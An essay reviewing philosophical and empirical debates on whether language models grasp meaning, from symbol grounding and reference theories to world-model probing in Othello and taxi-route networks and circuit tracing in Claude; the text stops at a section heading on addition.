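In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the difficulty of learning what symbols mean from other symbols alone. His example was a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word they look up leads only to more unfamiliar characters. They might become very quick at looking words up without ever discovering that one of them means "horse". To learn what the words mean, they would have to connect at least a few of them with something other than words.

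Harnad was writing about programs that moved symbols around by explicit rules, and he thought combining them with neural networks could solve the problem. A language model is a neural network, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it faces much the same difficulty. Relating the list of numbers for "horse" to the lists for other words doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about horses.

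Harnad is still unconvinced that fluency amounts to a mind. In *Doing and Feeling*, an undated post on his blog, he calls the models' eloquence and accuracy with words remarkable and so far unexplained. But he says a chatbot that detects and reports its own internal states feels no more than a burglar alarm does. This is a view about consciousness, and it leaves open whether the words of a system without feelings could have meaning.

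In another post on the blog, a user, presumably Harnad, shows the chatbot Claude a diagram of two triangles and asks for the size of an angle. Claude first answers 50 degrees and reaches the correct answer, 155, only after the user describes the diagram at length in words. The user remarks that Claude's words are "dissociated from the actual geometry". Claude's arithmetic is correct throughout, but it misses the marks showing that two sides are equal and keeps choosing the wrong angle. Evidently, a model can take in a picture and still connect it badly with the words for what it shows.

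### Meaning as a place in a web

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful though no such machine can exist. Even for ordinary objects, knowing what a word refers to seems to matter less than we might expect. We would recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, though we have never seen either. A stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too.

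In conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a web of other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of that role. On their view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like. People who didn't know that water was H<sub>2</sub>O also had an incomplete concept of it, but the word "water" still meant something to them.

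They think that a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people used those concepts when they wrote it, just as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. Whether a given model has succeeded is an empirical question, which researchers cannot answer by looking at its training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar view to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who wants researchers to study the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Researchers can map the representations of text-only models onto those of image models, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites this finding against the octopus argument.

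The best objection is that a web of relations can fit more than one set of things. Piantadosi and Hill's own example, the logical word "and", shows this. They say a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose a system has the unfamiliar symbols *p*, *q* and ∗, which combine as follows.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| *p* ∗ *p* | *p* |
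| *p* ∗ *q* | *q* |
| *q* ∗ *p* | *q* |
| *q* ∗ *q* | *q* |

If *p* stands for true and *q* for false, then ∗ means "and", because the result is true only when both inputs are. But if *p* stands for false and *q* for true, the same table describes "or". Adding a symbol for "not" wouldn't help, since it swaps the two values on both readings. To decide between the readings, we would have to know something about how people use the symbols, such as which value they aim for when they assert something.

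In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) extends this objection to a whole language. He imagines two communities in worlds so different that they share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, the same words, and the same probabilities for which word comes next. Nothing in a model trained on the first community's text would show which of the two worlds the text was about. He concludes that the model's words are not connected to any concepts.

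Nissani assumes that two such worlds are possible, but this is what is in doubt. If another community used a word alongside its words for husks, palms, milk and thousands of other things exactly as we use "coconut" alongside ours, the word would probably refer to something very like coconuts. However, his argument seems to hold for at least one pair of words, "left" and "right". People in a mirror image of our world would write almost exactly the same sentences as we do, but they would use "left" for the side we call right. So there may be things that no amount of text can teach, though this example affects very few words.

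Another problem, raised by Millière and Buckner, is that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, thought a concept's role had to include its links to perception and action, and a text-only model has no obvious counterpart to either. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly accepts that a theory based on inferences between sentences still needs some contact with the world. It is also unclear whether a model that has learned which words go together has learned which statements follow from which.

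Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they say only that models have part of what people have. Their account is convincing for "treaty" or "prime number", concepts that depend mostly on their relations to other concepts, but less so for "coconut", because a large part of that concept is how a coconut looks, feels and tastes.

### Reference through a chain of use

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen accept that meaning requires a link between words and the world, but argue that a model could have this link without any direct contact with the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), they ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts you the same words. Luke has just learned of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from one short sentence,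 which was false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

The ants haven't said anything, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, and the only thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. According to a theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from people who picked it up from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. In the same way, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

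If this is right, a model's training data is more than form, because each word has a history of people using it for something. Like Luke, the model doesn't need to know that history. The theory also answers Nissani's argument, since two worlds that produce identical text still have different histories. A model trained on our text would use "left" for our left, even though it could not work out which side that is.

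Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to anything. They note that this differs from Bender and Koller's question, which is whether a model can learn what its words refer to. A model's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model had no idea what coconuts are, just as the man in the first section could refer to tickling while thinking it was a skin disease. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply therefore supports a much weaker claim than that models understand words.

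The main objection is that it is unclear whether a model can have the intention needed to use a name. Kripke said that when we learn a name, we must intend to use it for the same thing as the person we learned it from. Without this requirement, someone who names a pet pig "Napoleon" would be talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Gary Ostertag for the objection. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention need not involve consciously thinking about reference, since small children use names without doing so. But they leave open whether a model can have even this simpler kind of intention.

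Others try to do without the intention. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Steffen Koch that a model's design can replace it, because the model's makers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. That would allow language models to refer, but it would apparently also allow a real parrot to refer to Napoleon, and reference would then be even weaker evidence that a system understands anything.

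Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to hold conversations on it, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. Most people probably would, but their judgment may depend on the fact that Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out. He also gets replies to what he writes, unlike a model in pretraining.

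### The library view

A book about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, though nobody thinks the book intends anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others see language models the same way, comparing them to libraries. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism and try to defend it as strongly as they can.

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish the basic meaning of what a person writes from the derivative meaning of a copy. If a loose page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to him, though nobody meant to make it. The obvious objection is that models write sentences that appear in no book. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another at random. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack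 Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, and possibly new. The name gets its meaning from earlier uses, and the sentence keeps the structure of the one a person wrote.

By contrast, a program that picked every word at random might occasionally produce the same sentence, but only by accident, so the individual words would have meaning but the sentence would not. For the sentence to have meaning, the output must depend reliably on the features that made the original text meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald think that a language model's output can do this. If so, a model could produce any number of original sentences and still, like a library, not be a speaker.

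They then raise a problem they find harder to answer. Models can invent names for new things, including things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier text uses the name for that thing, so the model cannot have copied the reference. The simplest explanation is that the model means the name to stand for the thing. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who finds this theory at all plausible should take the new names as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

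A defender of the library view could reply that the person reading the name gives it a reference. This works for a chatbot that names a character in a story, but less well for an agent that creates a file with an unusual name and uses that name an hour later to open it, without anyone reading either step. If the name is wrong, the computer returns an error regardless of how a reader would interpret it. But we don't have to conclude that the agent has beliefs and desires. Pepp suggests that a simpler ability to have a particular thing in mind might be enough for new names, and critics of the theory about beliefs will say that an assumption can be useful without being true.

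### Giving internal states the job of tracking the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for meaning in the internal states that produce a model's words. They draw on philosophical theories about how something in a brain comes to represent something else. To represent a thing, a state must carry information about it and must also have a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, whereas a smoke alarm is meant to signal fires and fails when burnt toast sets it off.

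Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text can give a model information about the world. Most people have never seen enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others, and a model can learn from what people write in a similar way. Pretraining, however, rewards a model for predicting the text even when the text is false. If a text says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model is rewarded for predicting "Sydney". In post-training, a reviewer who knows that the capital is Canberra will rank that answer low. The model's internal states then have a function that depends on facts about Australia, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states can be about Australia.

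But reviewers reward answers that seem true to them. If most of them thought Australia's capital was Sydney, training would reward "Sydney". So perhaps the function of the model's internal states is to predict what reviewers will accept, and they represent nothing beyond that. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that reviewers' opinions about capitals are mostly correct, and that the facts explain why reviewers approve of some answers and reject others. This is plausible for capitals, but less so for questions that reviewers cannot check. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but only for computer code.

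Coelho Mollo and Millière also say they are not claiming that models understand anything. They think having states that are about the world is likely a step towards understanding, but probably not enough for it.

Their argument also applies to models that take in more than text. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict how the recordings continue. This network would contain far more information about how things look and move than a language model does. But its function would still be to predict recordings, just as a base model's function is to predict text. They conclude that a system doesn't need images or a body to represent the world, and that having them isn't enough, because what matters is what the training rewards.

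### What is left once models see pictures and run programs

Bender and Koller conceded in 2020 that their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks that link texts by their meaning, such as reading comprehension. They also named several kinds of data from which a system might learn meaning, and developers now use something close to each.

| What might teach meaning, according to Bender and Koller | What developers use now |
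|---|---|
| Text paired with photographs | Images with captions |
| Conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful | Answers ranked by human reviewers |
| Java programs with their inputs and outputs | Code that the model writes, runs and tests |

The last row is the clearest example. Their Java example depended on a model that had no information about what programs do. When someone pointed out that GitHub also contains tests with inputs and expected outputs, they agreed that a system might learn what Java means from these tests if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. A model that runs its own code and gets the results has much more to learn from.

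Bender and Koller also cited evidence from children. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, although television has pictures and sound. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin sounds from a person who played with them, but not from a screen. They concluded that children need to share attention with someone, and that machines won't learn meaning from form alone either. If children are a guide, adding images to a model's training should help less than letting it act and get responses. Running code and answering people's questions are limited forms of this, though neither is much like a parent and a baby looking at the same dog.

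Bender and Koller argued that, in general, a system can learn meaning to the extent that its data reflects what people intend. By that principle, how much meaning current systems can learn will vary from word to word. Training on pictures can teach a model what a coconut looks like, but not how heavy one feels.

Bender changed her position very little in her 2025 debate with Bubeck or her 2026 interview. Her description of a language model as trained only on the form of words fits pretraining, but the leading chatbots have long had the other kinds of training too, which the 2020 argument explicitly excludes. She could argue that a caption or a ranking is only more form, but she and Koller said otherwise in 2020. She could also argue that the extra training teaches models very little about what people mean. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the training data.

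## Do language models build internal models of the world?

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the only way to find out what a network has learned from text is to look inside it. Many researchers who do this are looking for a world model. Even people who disagree about whether language models have one, such as Ng and LeCun, link it to understanding. Mitchell, whom Gupta and Pruthi also quote, considers mental world models key to human understanding and describes them as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work".

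World models appeal to both sides because they would explain how someone copes with new situations. If a street is closed, a tourist who has only memorised the route from her hotel to the museum is lost, but one with a map in her head can find another way. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls the alternative to a world model "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process that produced the data.

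Some definitions of a world model are stricter than others. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes one as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the relations between its parts. A street map would meet this definition but not Gupta and Pruthi's, which also requires rules for how things change.

### When does a network represent something?

While a network processes a token, its activity at each layer is a list of numbers, *x*. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a particular fact from this list. Suppose they want to know whether a square on a game board is empty, black or white. They record *x* in thousands of positions where they know the answer, adjust the probe until it answers correctly, and test it on positions they held back. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* for each possible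 answer and turns the three sums into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(*Wx*)

Here *W* holds the weights, and softmax is the same conversion that a language model uses to turn its scores into probabilities.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change *x* so that the probe gives a different answer, then run the rest of the network and check whether its output changes to match. Almost any damage to a network will change its output, so the output has to change in the way they predicted.

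Philosophers usually add that a representation must be able to be wrong, as the smoke alarm in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example can be. Training can make a network's internal state capable of being wrong. If the network predicts well only when that state matches the board, and training shaped the state for that reason, then a mismatch is an error.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions for an internal model from the philosophical literature. The structure of the representation has to match the structure of what it represents, and the system has to use that match. A probe is evidence that the structures match, and an intervention is evidence that the system uses the match.

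### Learning Othello from lists of moves

The network that impressed Ng plays Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Players must place each new disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of their own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not build in the facts that there is a board, that C5 is next to D5, or that discs change colour. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

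The version trained on random games produced an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The championship version did so 5 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. But slightly more complex probes, with two layers, got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. So the trained network's activity contained the positions of the discs, even though its input never included them.

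To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed that information inside the network. For example, in the opening position, Black plays C5 and traps the white disc on D5, which turns black. Suppose we now change the network's activity so that the probe shows a white disc on D5.

| Internal board | Legal replies for White |
|---|---|
| As played, with D5 black | C4, C6, E6 |
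| Edited, with D5 white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

If the network uses its internal board, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. It can't have learned these replies from its training games, because Black's first move always turns a disc and so no legal game leads to the edited board.

Li and colleagues tested this edit on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. For each position, they took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted every illegal move included and every legal one left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to 0.12 for possible positions and from about 2.6 to 0.06 for impossible ones. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 positions.

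The edit also satisfies the philosophers' condition, at least artificially. It makes the network's state misrepresent the game, and the network's predictions are then wrong in just the way we would expect from a player who misremembered one disc.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the activity that stands for a black disc on one move stands for a white disc on the next. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to over 99 percent. They could also change the network's predictions by adding the right list of numbers to its activity. A probe may therefore fail only because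 researchers looked for the information in the wrong terms.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods, which work when few squares are empty. Editing its internal representation of the board still changes its predictions this late in the game, so it seems to use several methods at once.

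### Places and dates in Llama 2

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has never processed a sentence. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They entered names such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra" into the base models (the versions before post-training) and trained linear probes to read off latitude and longitude, or a date.

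The table gives *R*<sup>2</sup> for names the probe was not trained on. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average place or date.

| Names | Number | Smallest model (7 billion weights) | Largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
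| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

These figures are impressive for networks trained on text, but some of the accuracy may come from the probe. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's location from its own training and then place every French town in the middle of France. It would score well worldwide even though the model didn't represent where any country is.

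Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model itself had learned the geography by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7 to 16 percent when the place's country was left out, while guessing would give 50 percent. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this only weak evidence that the model itself has learned the geography.

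They also found single neurons that respond to location or date, and used simple interventions to check that the model uses them. They claim to have found only the "basic ingredients" of a world model. Storing accurate coordinates doesn't require understanding, since an atlas contains more accurate ones than any of these networks and understands nothing. Stronger evidence would be a model using its map, for example to work out which countries a plane would cross on a route that nobody has written about.

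### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99 percent of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

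A better test looks further ahead. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, every sequence of turns open to one is open to the other. So a network with the right map should allow the same continuations after both routes. Formally, a network recovers a map if, for every state *q* and every sequence of turns *s* that leads to *q*,

*L*<sub>network</sub>(*s*) = *L*<sub>map</sub>(*q*)

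where *L* is the set of continuations that the network or the map allows.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and constructed routes between them. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks. The networks had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights and trained on up to 4.7 billion tokens.

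Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and 97 percent of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. But on a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place, the first network scored 0.10, and the network trained on wandering scored 0.50. The true map scores 1. Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by that second network's directions, and it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another. They also drew a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate. It was much closer to the real map, so random mistakes alone could not explain the impossible streets.

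Detours exposed the same weakness. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 percent chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99 to 66 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell to 6 percent. This network gave almost perfect directions when it was not diverted, but it handled detours poorly, like a person who has memorised a single route.

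The network trained on wandering handled detours far better, and Beckmann and colleagues have since found a good map inside it. At 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. They could also usually tell from the activity which intersection a turn would lead to. When they edited the taxi's position in the activity to a different intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the correct turn from there.

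They think the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It has only 1,600 numbers at each layer to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. This error accounts for about a quarter of the network's illegal turns and is a naturally occurring example of an incorrect representation.

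If this explanation is right, continually strengthening the network's representation of its correct position should help. Doing so raised its success with detours from 63 to 72 percent and its score for consistent continuations from 0.52 to 0.69, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

Beckmann and colleagues' defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, for which they could read only 13 and 17 percent of intersections with the same accuracy. These networks had the worst maps, presumably because shortest routes include no examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed at once when they forced it to play moves it hadn't chosen.

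### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and other colleagues looked for a deeper kind of model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The difference is the one between Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton, who explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *r*<sup>2</sup>

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained a network on planetary orbits and asked whether it had learned Newton's law or only something like Kepler's.

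The researchers couldn't ask the network what law it had learned, so they tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, then after a little extra training on forces it should predict other forces in line with Newton's laws. The network predicted the paths of planets very accurately, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's laws. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit those force predictions, it produced a nonsensical law.

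*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a network about the size of GPT-2 failed in this way even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear. Evidently a network can predict accurately without any grasp of the cause, as Kepler did. But training rewarded this network only for predicting positions, so the result is better evidence of what prediction alone can leave out than of whether a network could find a law if the task required one.

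### From small networks to chatbots

Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next token, learned to track a board it never received as input and used that board to produce its moves. This refutes the general claim that a network trained this way can learn only correlations between tokens. Language models have the same basic design, so they may be able to do something similar.

We can't infer from the Othello network that large language models build internal models of the world. That network had to learn only one game, and its training covered the game thoroughly. Human writing is more like championship games than random ones, because people mostly write about what interests them and seldom describe, for example, what would happen if they put their shoes in the oven. A language model trained on it may represent some subjects accurately but have only memorised patterns in the text about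 others. However, human writing is far more varied than taxi routes, and post-training adds feedback that none of these small networks had.

The failures are also hard to generalise from. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better at the taxi task, but that wider layers hardly helped. So some of the taxi networks' weaknesses may come from their particular design.

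Vafa and colleagues did test some general language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored 0.21 for consistency. This result dates from 2024, though, and the researchers observed only the models' answers. Beckmann and colleagues showed with the taxi network that a model can have a good internal map and still give inconsistent answers because it uses the map badly.

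To tell these explanations apart in a commercial model, researchers need access to its internal activity, which outsiders rarely have. They also need a correct description of the subject to compare that activity with. A game board or a street map provides one, but nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a novel describes. Researchers can also look inside a model with circuit tracing, which follows the steps the model takes towards an answer.

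### Reversed roles and the brain

To picture the event a sentence describes, a reader has to keep track of who did what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, compared how models and brains do this. They wrote six groups of sentences, 108 in total, and the sentences within each group shared many words. One sentence was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and another was "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all the sentences in a brain scanner.

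For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the two were in the readers' brain activity and in a model's representations. They then checked whether pairs that were more alike in the brain were also more alike in the model. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no match. The table gives the results for pairs from the same group, in the brain's language regions.

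| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring their order | −0.204 |
| Transformers, the usual design of language models (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between its words | 0.047 |
| Words sorted by their role in the event | 0.070 |

The eight transformers that Fodor and colleagues tested treated sentences with reversed roles as too similar. These were USE, ERNIE 2.0, SentBERT, DefSent, AMRBart, S3BERT, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Most of them are designed to condense a sentence into a single list of numbers, and none was a leading chatbot. The news site Infobae nevertheless presented the findings as being about the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

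The comparison with the brain is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity either, even though the raters understood the sentences. GPT-4's own ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.84 for pairs from the same group, higher than any other method. The model that matched the brain best used GPT-4 to identify the role of each word.

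Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers represent who did what to whom in a sentence, but conclude that the models don't combine this information with the meanings of the words the way the brain does. This is some evidence against Hinton's claim that people understand language in much the same way as these models, though the models could still understand the sentences in some other way.

### Is a world model enough?

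Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a perfect world model might not amount to understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that stand up again after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, we line up 641 dominoes at the entrance and push the first. Dominoes fall along one branch if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't.

Suppose someone asks why a certain domino in the first branch never falls. An observer with a perfect model of every domino could answer that its neighbour never fell, and could explain the neighbour the same way. These answers are true, but the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about the position of any domino.

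Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about proofs. A reader can check that each step follows from the one before without seeing why the steps come in that order. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought most people need to see this before they feel they understand. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime one greater than a multiple of four is a sum of two squares, but struggle to say why it works. For physics, Gupta and Pruthi follow the philosopher Karl Popper. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons jump between fixed orbits. In Popper's view, someone who can picture the jumps perfectly still doesn't understand the theory if they don't know that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

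One could reply that a world model can include states other than those of the dominoes, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any state we like, no failure could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model.

Researchers can test whether a network has the added states, so adding them isn't only a matter of words, and this answer isn't a good one. They could train a network to predict the dominoes, probe it for a state that represents whether the number is prime, and edit that state to see if the network now predicts that the other branch will fall. If it doesn't, the network has no such state or doesn't use it. Their argument does establish that finding a model of the dominoes isn't enough, and that we have to ask which facts a network models as well as how accurately.

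The Bohr example is harder to answer this way, because knowing what problem a theory solves is different from predicting what atoms do. But a language model is likely to have the opposite weakness to the one Gupta and Pruthi describe. It can probably explain well why Bohr proposed his theory, because its training data contains many accounts of this. It is less certain that the model could work out what light his atoms would give off if the orbits were different.

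## What happens inside a model when it answers correctly?

In the Othello and taxi experiments, researchers knew the correct board or map and looked for it in the network. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no known board or map. Circuit tracing works backwards from a single answer to find which internal states produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a range of answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

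### How circuit tracing works

Single neurons reveal little about what a model is doing, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Claude. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), calls this network a "replacement model". It has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, so each feature is more likely to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

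They then run a prompt through the replacement model and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram with features as points and contributions as arrows. They delete whatever hardly affects the answer and group similar features by hand.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

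Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Where the replacement fails to match Claude's activity, they make up the difference with an error term that nobody can interpret. The replacement may also reach the same result as Claude through different steps.

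Another gap is attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The replacement model copies Claude's attention patterns, so the diagram doesn't show why Claude drew on one word and not another. When Claude names the opposite of "small", the diagram leaves out a crucial step that works through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added a way to explain these patterns, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a method that traces attention without a replacement model.

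Because the diagrams have so many gaps, a missing step is weak evidence that the model didn't take it. If a step appears in the diagram and also passes the test in Claude itself, that is much better evidence that the model did take it.

### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

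Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model reaches "Austin" in two ways. The features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt, and these combine with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also raise the probability of "Austin" directly.

The researchers then changed these features in Claude.

| Change | What Claude names |
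|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | Sacramento |

Researchers gave Claude a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then replaced its internal features for Texas with California features taken from the same prompt about Oakland. This in effect made the model treat Dallas as a Californian city, and it answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, we would not expect this change to produce that answer. People who attribute understanding to models can fairly say that Claude combined two facts to answer the question.

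Those who deny that models understand can reply that the facts are only stored associations. Someone could get the same answer from two card indexes, one listing the state for each city and the other the capital of each state. But that person would have to know to look up the state in the first index and then its capital in the second, and here the model connects the two steps itself.

The direct route gives the sceptic a better argument, because we can't tell from the answer "Austin" alone how much the step through Texas contributed. Lindsey and colleagues also cite studies in which models didn't take both steps, or failed because the second step came too late. A model works through its layers in order, and it may identify the state only after it has passed the layers that could have supplied the capital. It then gets the question wrong even though it has learned both facts.

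The same method shows that a model can prepare words well before it writes them. Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also activated the features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, but these cases show that a model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time.

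### Adding 36 and 59

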